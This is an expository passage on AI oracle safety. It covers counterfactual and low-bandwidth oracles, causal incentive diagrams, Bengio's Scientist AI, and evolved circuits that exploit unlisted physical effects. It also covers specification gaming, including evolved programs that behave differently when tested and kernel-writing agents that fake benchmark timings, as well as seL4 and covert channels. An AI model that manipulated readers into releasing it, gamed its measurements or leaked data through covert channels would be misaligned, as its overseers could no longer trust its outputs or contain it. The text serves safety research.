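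But the bank is worse off, because the chance of a run rose from 10% with a forecast of 0 to 50% with a perfectly accurate forecast. Retraining removed the incentive to misreport, but depositors still react to the forecast.

More than one forecast may also be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of the bank example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining from a forecast of 0.55 ends near 0.1, and retraining from 0.65 ends near 0.9, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. The special rules for yes-or-no questions do no better, because they favor either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on the rule.

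### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes a much more pessimistic assumption. It considers an oracle of unlimited intelligence with many possible answers, at least one of which would eventually persuade people to release it. Because release brings the highest possible reward, an ordinary oracle would choose that answer. The paper proposes two designs that remove this incentive.

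The first is the counterfactual oracle. Each time it answers, a random device decides whether to erase the answer before anyone reads it. Erasure happens with a small probability. When it does, an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. When it doesn't, the oracle receives a reward of 0, shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. With I equal to 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is:

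R = I · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle gets no reward in any episode where someone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F if nobody sees the answer.

Suppose the bank has a 0.1 chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. The expected loss in an erased episode is (p − 0.1)² + 0.09, which is lowest at p = 0.1. The oracle therefore reports 0.1, no matter how rare erasures are, and has no incentive to push the bank towards either extreme.

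When people do read this answer, the chance of a run rises to 0.18. The oracle correctly predicted the chance of a run if nobody read its answer, but the depositors wanted to know the actual chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company on course for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody read the prediction, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. Once it has learned perfectly, it underestimates every profitable company by 3/13 of its actual profit when people read the prediction.

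The experiment confirms that a model can learn to answer the hypothetical question. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system capable of manipulation, because a network with one hidden layer that outputs a single number couldn't manipulate anyone.

A counterfactual oracle is well suited to giving warnings because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that people will prove false by acting on them. An oracle scored on published answers would have a reason to avoid such predictions. A counterfactual oracle could report that an epidemic will kill thousands, and its score would not fall if the city reacted and prevented the deaths.

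The design also has practical limits. The oracle learns only when the device erases an answer, so with erasure in 1% of episodes, 1,000 scored answers require about 100,000 questions. The automatic system must be impossible to manipulate and able to judge the answer without help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer.

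Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the device erases the first oracle's answer. In the bank example, the second oracle would report 0.1, depositors would read it, and the chance of a run would be 0.18. If the first oracle foresaw this, it would report 0.18. Its answer would then describe a world in which people read an oracle's forecast, which the erasure was supposed to prevent.

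The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer in the real world. The drawback is that this model must accurately predict what happens when nobody reads an answer.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts the possible answers instead. The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that people have drawn up in advance and believe to be harmless. In the extreme case, the only options are "yes" and "no". With one-word answers, the oracle can't write a misleading argument or persuade people to release it.

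Because people read and reward every answer from the low-bandwidth oracle, it can answer questions that no automatic system could judge. For example, it might choose one research project from a list. The funder pays for that project and for another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective, which makes the design more widely useful but also gives the oracle an incentive to pick projects that will impress the funder, whether or not they are the most valuable.

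Restricting the oracle to a list of answers does not limit the effect of each answer. One bit was enough to cut the power to a million houses, and it can also be enough to ruin a bank. Suppose depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. If the oracle earns a point for being right, both answers are right 90% of the time, so it has no preference between a safe bank and a ruined one. In the version with a base probability of 0.12, "yes" is right 92% of the time and "no" only 88%, so the oracle says "yes", which is likely to ruin the bank.

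Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and suggest asking only certain questions. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. A question about tomorrow's weather meets this condition. The bank question with a base probability of 0.12 fails it, because "no" would be right 88% of the time if the oracle stayed silent, but "yes" is the better choice if depositors hear the answer. To apply this test, the questioner has to know roughly how people will react, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

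Several harmless answers can also add up to a harmful message. The oracle must therefore have a short horizon, with a goal that covers only its next answer. Using several oracles doesn't help unless people can check each answer separately. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't reward the first oracle until they have both halves, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Even if each half comes from a list of 32 safe answers, the halves can form 1,024 pairs that nobody has checked.

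### Tracing incentives with causal diagrams

Both designs try to break the link between an answer's effect on people and the oracle's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for whether a designer has succeeded. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences. One point is the agent's decision, and one or more are its utility, which here is the score. The arrows can't form a loop.

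An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if influencing X would change how well it does. Formally, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while everything else went on as before. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U. In other words, the decision would still matter to the agent if the decision could affect the world only through X.

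Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some set of numbers consistent with the arrows, so a path doesn't show that the incentive exists in a particular case or how strong it is. If there is no path, the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are.

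For the bank, there are three situations to draw:

- **Ordinary oracle:** report → depositors → run → score, and also report → score
- **Counterfactual oracle, answer erased:** depositors → run → score, and also report → score
- **Counterfactual oracle, answer read:** report → depositors → run, with no arrow into the score

In the first diagram, the report affects the score through the depositors, so the oracle may have a reason to influence them. The calculation above shows that it has one. In the second, the report affects the score directly, because the scoring system compares it with what happened, but no path goes through the depositors. In the third, the report affects the depositors, but nothing they do affects the score.

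The designer has to diagram the second and third situations separately, because a single diagram of both would contain all the arrows of the first situation. The test would then indicate a possible incentive that the design has removed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle changing causal relationships poorly.

The same method can suggest how to repair a system. If a program recommends posts and gets a reward for every click, its posts can affect the clicks by changing the user's opinions. It may learn to show posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The program then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, as long as the separate model doesn't count the effect of earlier posts on what the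 user clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a similar test to intention and finds that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility.

Still, the test covers only incentives, not effects. In the third diagram, the oracle's report raises the chance of a run from 0.1 to 0.18, although the oracle has no incentive to raise it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy would cause.

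The test is also only as reliable as the diagram. Suppose staff at the newspaper leak a quarter of the erased forecasts, and depositors react to a leaked forecast as they would to a published one. The chance of a run in an erased episode is then 0.1 + 0.2p on average, and the oracle's best report is 0 instead of 0.1. The leak is a side channel, which adds an arrow the designer didn't draw. An oracle that learned from its scores would gradually come to exploit the leak, even if nobody at the newspaper knew about it.

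### Learners that change their own data

Unlike the ideal oracle, most machine-learning systems don't calculate their own influence. Researchers have therefore tested whether training can produce the same behaviour in systems that weren't designed to look ahead.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) describes a simple test in which a learner could give up some reward now to put itself in a better position for the next step. The designers wanted the learner to consider only the present and take the immediate reward. Some learners failed when the researchers added an outer training loop, which compared several learners over a longer period and copied the more successful ones. This loop favoured learners that had improved their own future inputs, although the inner loop gave them no reason to do so. In these tests, moving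 learners between environments during training prevented the failure, because a learner no longer benefited from reward it had given up earlier.

Language models can produce a similar effect without further training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model write Twitter posts to attract more engagement. As the model revised its earlier posts over successive rounds, they attracted more engagement but also became more toxic. Testing one answer at a time would have missed much of this, because the harm built up as the model's outputs became its inputs.

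Both experiments used an earlier generation of systems in artificial settings, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues' short-sighted model learned to plant hints in its summaries once the approval it received depended on how a reader reacted. Chatbots that learn from users' approval also tend to flatter them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that this can harm psychologically vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. These chatbots only answer questions, but their training has selected answers for their effect on the reader.

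### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a predictor that never acquires such an incentive. He and his colleagues described the design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. In June of that year, he launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal to develop it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports initial funding of $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million.

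Earlier work on oracles was usually about how to contain a powerful system that already had goals. Bengio and colleagues hope to train the predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop goals. Their 2026 paper describes the process in three stages.

First, a program labels the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues think it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn from statements about who said what. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data records that the society made this claim in 2025. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The predictor then has to explain why people made each claim, and it must always consider the claim being true as one explanation.

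In the second stage, the predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement y is true, given context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and the fixed dataset. A second program, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that would help answer the question, much as a proof sketch helps judge a conjecture. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too and averages over them.

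Finally, separate code determines whether to release the answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This part of the system does take consequences into account, but in code that people can inspect.

The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can add observations made after its release to the data for a later training run. But they can't, for instance, save several versions during training and keep whichever is most accurate after release, since this would favour versions that make the world more predictable. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop shows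 why this rule is needed.

### The bank example with a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a prediction as an intervention. Before releasing a number q, the code checks that the predictor still gives q as the probability when conditioned on people reading q. In the bank example, only 0.5 passes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all pass, and the code can choose 0.1 because it leads to the least harm. This is an improvement over repeated retraining, where the starting forecast determines the result.

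The code then measures harm in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a run. Withholding the forecast leaves this probability at 0.1, or log-odds of −2.2. Releasing a forecast of 0.5 raises it to 0.5, or log-odds of 0. If the limit on the increase is 1, the code withholds the forecast. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 0.1 would increase the log-odds by only 0.7 if released, but it would fail the accuracy check.

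Withholding an answer is sensible if silence is harmless, but it isn't always. For example, if depositors hear that the system refuses to comment on one particular bank, they may well withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that other cases need a separate analysis.

Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 50 released answers raised the log-odds of some harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, a 1% chance of harm would become a 60% chance. The safety argument therefore also depends on the assumption that a perfectly honest predictor would keep the total increase within an acceptable limit over the whole period of use.

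### What the theorem says

The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the log-odds of harm by more than an acceptable total even with the guardrail in place. It groups predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the honest posterior. At every step of training:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

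R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a suitable C exists. The substantive part of the argument is the case for R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require a predictor to make many coordinated mistakes, and that very few possible predictors make exactly those mistakes. Training doesn't reward the harm, so it doesn't directly favor those predictors.

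Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

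The example's weak point is its assumption that the 10,000 judgements are independent. A neural network doesn't store them separately. If it wrongly classed a certain style of flattery as harmless, it might misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the share of dangerous predictors could be closer to 1% than to one in 10^20,000. The paper's argument excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, but these would harm a user just as much as the mistakes it covers. Its case for a small R is more convincing for harms that need elaborate deception than for harms that could follow from a single error.

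The formal version of consequence-invariance also has a gap, which the paper illustrates with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals the released prediction, within limits, which means many different predictions would be accurate. An invariant predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

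### Objections and the state of the work in 2026

A long-standing objection to safety arguments based on honesty is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Researchers call the problem of getting at the rest "eliciting latent knowledge". A related worry is that training might produce a network that has its own internal goal, gives coherent explanations, and misleads people only on the questions that matter. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer forces much of the reasoning into ordinary sentences, which people can check, and that any remaining deception would require the coordinated mistakes that their theorem addresses. They concede that this only partly solves the first problem. The second half of the reply relies on R and C being small, so it isn't evidence that they are.

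Neither number can be calculated directly. The paper suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The ban on selecting predictors by their consequences covers only a single training run. A company could still select for influence by keeping the training methods that scored best after release, as with repeated runs of Hibbard's reporting agent. The ban would therefore have to cover how the company chooses its training methods as well as the code it runs.

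A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. If a planning program uses it to find which of a thousand actions would make the most money, the combined system is an agent, and the predictor's honest answers make that agent more capable. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of such combinations or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) takes a similar view of the limits. It treats Scientist AI as one useful component that can warn of risks, and proposes independent verification and operational controls across the rest of the system.

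LawZero announced the safety argument on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper gives requirements for the program that labels the data, but no finished algorithm. Its claims about how well the predictor will understand ordinary language are supported by informal arguments rather than experiments. It also says the predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, so a full version would need its own large-scale training, though it suggests researchers could first test the method by adapting an existing model.

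Bengio told The Guardian, as relayed by TRT World, that the aim is to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thinks this scale is necessary because a predictor that supervises an agent should be at least as intelligent as the agent. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he was increasingly confident that the approach could work within a reasonable time, though he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still focused on autonomous agents.

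## Circuits evolved on physical hardware

The argument that an oracle is safe depends on the designer having identified every path from its answers to its score. In the bank example, a leak at the newspaper added a path the designer had missed, and an oracle that learned from its scores would come to exploit it. Something similar happened in two experiments with physical electronic circuits. Both used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, tests them all and breeds the next set mainly from the best. The algorithm had no plan and no model of the world, but it produced circuits that relied on physical effects nobody had accounted for.

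### Telling two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical function and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the circuit, allowing about 10⁵⁴² configurations.

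The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock or a few external components to time the waves, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

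Thompson started with 50 random strings. For each one, a computer configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

score = 1/10 · |k₁ · (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

A circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ were nearly equal, and Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small quirks in the measurement favoured these useless circuits, and evolution got stuck on them.

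The best circuit in each generation passed unchanged into the next. The algorithm bred the other 49 from parents it picked by rank, with the top circuit expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. Each new string had 2.7 random bit changes on average. Each test took five seconds, so the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best of the original 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no remaining faults on an oscilloscope.

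### Cells that no wire connects to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 working cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, so according to the circuit diagram they couldn't influence it. Yet when he froze one whose output wasn't connected to anything, the circuit performed much worse. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

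How the circuit kept time is also not fully understood. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) attributes the timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a little charge.

The chip's temperature ranged from about 26 °C to 36 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case, the output started to flick briefly to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories about evolutionary algorithms, states that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. This makes the circuit sound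 more delicate than it was, since those conditions spanned about 10 °C.

The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon where it evolved. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. In later tests, the original circuit did worse on a second chip of the same model.

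Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly on the others. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. His target was 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but he provided only ten transistors. The transistors plugged into a board he had designed, the "evolvable motherboard", whose electronic switches could connect the components in any combination.

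Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. The score was:

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

score = a, otherwise

In this formula, a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency in hertz, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. A steadier frequency scores higher. A perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz gets 25,000k for its frequency, while a signal that averages 20 kHz but varies between 19 and 21 kHz gets about 18,100k.

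Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits weren't oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals were steady enough for the circuits to score well because the 20 readings took only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

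These radio circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board, connected to an open switch, as their aerial. An open switch is meant to act as a gap in the circuit, but its very high resistance made the input sensitive enough to pick up faint signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody put a hand nearby.

Layzell set the 60 Hz threshold so that a circuit couldn't earn a frequency score from mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain. The threshold excluded mains hum but not other outside signals, such as radio.

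Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory's equipment. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had been their path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted by means he hadn't expected, but the radio circuits scored well without doing what Layzell wanted, only because the test was too short and rewarded amplification.

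### How a blind search finds unlisted effects

The same process produced both results:

1. The algorithm changes some of a circuit's settings at random.
2. The hardware responds according to physics, including effects that the circuit diagram leaves out.
3. An instrument turns part of that response into a number.
4. The algorithm favours the settings with the highest numbers.

The algorithm selects circuits by their scores, regardless of how they achieved them. If one change raises the score by 0.01 through a wire and another raises it by 0.02 through the power supply, the algorithm favours the second. The search can therefore use any physical influence on the measurement, whether or not the designer listed it, provided that the influence affects some circuits more than others and lasts long enough for selection to reward it repeatedly. The PCs' radio signals met both conditions, but a single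 burst of static would be too brief.

A simulation removes most of these influences, because a simulated circuit can respond only to what the programmer has included. Bird and Layzell therefore argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible. They describe a simulation of the successful oscillators that included all the parasitic capacitance expected in the real circuit. The simulated circuits failed to oscillate, so the simulation still lacked something that mattered, even though the researchers were looking for unlisted effects.

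### Unlisted paths without a goal

In these experiments, the counterpart of an action set is the list of configurations, together with the connections that the circuit diagram allows. The real hardware had more connections than the diagram, which is good evidence that an action channel can be wider than the action set. However, the radio was an unlisted input, so the PCs are a better example of an unlisted output. Nobody had set them up to broadcast to the circuits, but their signals determined which circuits survived.

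Neither circuit took an instrumental action. A circuit that amplifies a radio signal has no goal and makes no predictions, and the algorithm ranked circuits only by their current scores, without predicting future ones. The circuits also didn't resist correction, and the researchers could reset the hardware, rewrite a configuration or change the scoring at any time.

Selection can still defeat a safeguard without any intention. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria evolved small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested it in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while, copying rates began to rise anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he used in the test.

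Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An observer who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that the programs were hiding something from Ofria.

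Like these circuits, Hibbard's reporting agent has no motive to act outside its listed actions. It is safer than the circuits because its score is calculated rather than physically measured. But if engineers built several versions of the agent and kept the fastest, physical effects would influence the selection again.

### Digital systems

Digital design removes much of the variation that these circuits exploited. A logic gate that receives a slightly low voltage for a 1 passes on a clean 1, so small disturbances disappear instead of accumulating. A clock makes the circuit wait until its gates have settled before it uses their outputs. Thompson's chip was intended for digital circuits, but without a clock or the usual design rules, evolution could use its gates as analogue amplifiers. Researchers still evolve circuits this way. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance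 of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) reports an example on a low-cost hobbyist board.

These protections keep outside disturbances from changing a calculation, but they don't stop the machine from affecting its surroundings. For example, the PCs whose radio signals reached Layzell's circuits were ordinary digital computers. A Faraday cage like the one around BoMAI's room would block such signals, but it wouldn't stop programs that share a processor from affecting one another's running time.

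Software also has unlisted effects. Lehman and colleagues describe a program evolved to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, which quickly achieved almost perfect scores in simulation. It applied an enormous braking force that overflowed the computer's number format, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. In a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, another evolved program won many games by playing extremely distant moves. Its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory while enlarging their stored boards to include the move.

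In a third case, researchers restricted a robot arm's actions by disabling its gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected that the arm could only push a small box around. The search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and became wedged between them, which let the arm carry the box.

These stories show that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. In a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues add 26 cases from across machine learning and argue that large models trained on internet data still have these problems and can make them worse.

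The closest recent parallel to the radio is AI systems that write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. These systems are scored on running time, so anything that lowers the measured time can raise the score. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a benchmark timed only the chip's main queue of work, and reinforcement learning produced code that moved work to other queues. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that could store their first answer and return it again. Unlike Thompson's algorithm, a coding agent may understand what a timer is, so these cases could have involved some planning. The reported speedups don't show whether they did, because blind selection would also favour code that lowered the measured time without running faster.

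One defence is to keep the measurement out of the agent's reach, an explicit principle in *CANN Bench* (2026) for testing generated kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes an evaluation system that fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache before every timed run and checks that the timing functions haven't been replaced. It also calculates the shortest time the hardware should need and flags any faster result for inspection. This check would miss a fake time of 60 if the ordinary time were 100 and the calculated minimum were 50.

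People can read and rerun the code that produced a fake time, whereas Layzell's simulation couldn't reproduce what his circuits were doing. New exploits still appear, so human reviewers check every solution that might become the benchmark's new baseline.

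## A verified operating-system kernel

Cohen and colleagues assumed that BoMAI's computer would run a formally verified operating system, whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. The leading example is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls how programs use memory, the processor and devices. seL4's developers proved that it stops programs from passing information to one another except where its configuration allows it.

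### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The customer can't block access to the data, because the program needs it to do its job. The customer may also never discover a leak, whereas a program that does its job badly at least produces wrong answers as evidence.

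Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as saving the data to a file that the owner can read. Others use things that nobody meant to carry data. If the program charges for its work, it can encode data in the bill. A bill from $10.00 to $10.99 has 100 possible values, enough for about 6.6 bits. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can detect the slowdown. Lampson called paths like this "covert channels". A suitable code can get a message through despite noise, as long as the program's effect isn't zero.

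The simplest remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. The operating system therefore has to be trustworthy and block every path by which data could leak. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every such path in even a moderately complex system. A less demanding option, for customers who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much data covert channels can carry.

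### Non-interference

Researchers later found a way to rule out leaks without listing the paths. Suppose a payroll program and a weather program share a computer, and the payroll program must not send anything to the weather program. The system satisfies non-interference if the weather program observes the same things whatever the payroll program does.

For example, suppose the kernel numbers new files in order, whichever program creates them. The weather program's first file is number 4 if the payroll program has already created three files, and number 6 if it has created five. The payroll program can therefore send a message by choosing how many files to create, so the system fails the test. If each program has its own numbering, the weather program's first file is always number 1 and this leak disappears.

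To state this more exactly, let s ~ t mean that the weather program can't distinguish the machine states s and t, and that the schedule for running programs has reached the same point in both. For two completely isolated programs, the condition is:

if s ~ t, then sₙ ~ tₙ for every n

Here sₙ and tₙ are the states n steps after s and t. The salaries in s and t can be completely different, but the data the weather program can read must be the same in sₙ and tₙ for every n.

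The kernel can also allow some flows and forbid others. The condition then compares only states that also agree on the data of every program permitted to send. An AI agent allowed to email people can therefore put anything in the emails without violating non-interference.

### The seL4 proofs

The seL4 team first proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team finished on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. The proof took about 25 person-years.

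This proof rules out programming errors, but the specification itself might permit a leak. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues addressed this in *seL4* (2013) by proving that the kernel enforces a form of non-interference. Their proof applied to the 8,830 lines of C that ran on two generations of 32-bit Arm processors, and it assumed that all the software running on the kernel was malicious and working together.

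Murray and colleagues worked mainly with the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then used functional correctness to show that the result also held for the code. Functional correctness alone does not guarantee this. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only that it return an integer. Code that returned a secret integer would meet this specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every such free choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

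The work also exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when a program gives up the last reference to it. When the payroll program gives up its reference to a shared object, the result can therefore depend on whether the weather program still has one. The team solved this by requiring an extra copy of every shared reference, stored where no program can delete it.

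The proof has a long list of assumptions:

- The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly.
- The hardware behaves as the model describes.
- About 450 lines of assembly code and the kernel's start-up code are correct.
- The initial set-up gives each program the right permissions and includes the extra copies.
- The computer uses a single processor, and devices can't access memory directly.
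- The timer is the only device that can interrupt the processor.

A proof's trusted base consists of the parts it assumes to be correct and doesn't check. seL4's trusted base has shrunk over time. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

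Version 17.0.0 of seL4, also announced that year, fixed problems, some of them relevant to security, in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs' scope. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of these problems. People who rely on seL4 therefore need to know exactly which code the proofs cover. The fixes don't show that the verified code has no faults.

They also need to know what the proofs establish about that code. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has fully proved that the specification matches the English reference manual. A programmer who reads the manual's description of what happens when a program waits for a signal may reasonably assume that the proofs guarantee this behavior, but they don't yet. Sison's team had almost finished the missing proofs for some of these cases.

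### What the model leaves out

Suppose the weather program reads the number 17 from its own memory in two runs that differ only in what the payroll program did beforehand. The read takes 10 nanoseconds in one run and 80 in the other. The weather program gets the same number both times, so the runs are identical in the model, but a program with a clock can tell them apart.

Such differences are common because processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that are faster than main memory. If the payroll program's work displaces the weather program's data from a shared cache, the weather program runs more slowly, which creates a timing channel. The seL4 verification doesn't model time, so it can't support any claims about timing channels, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges.

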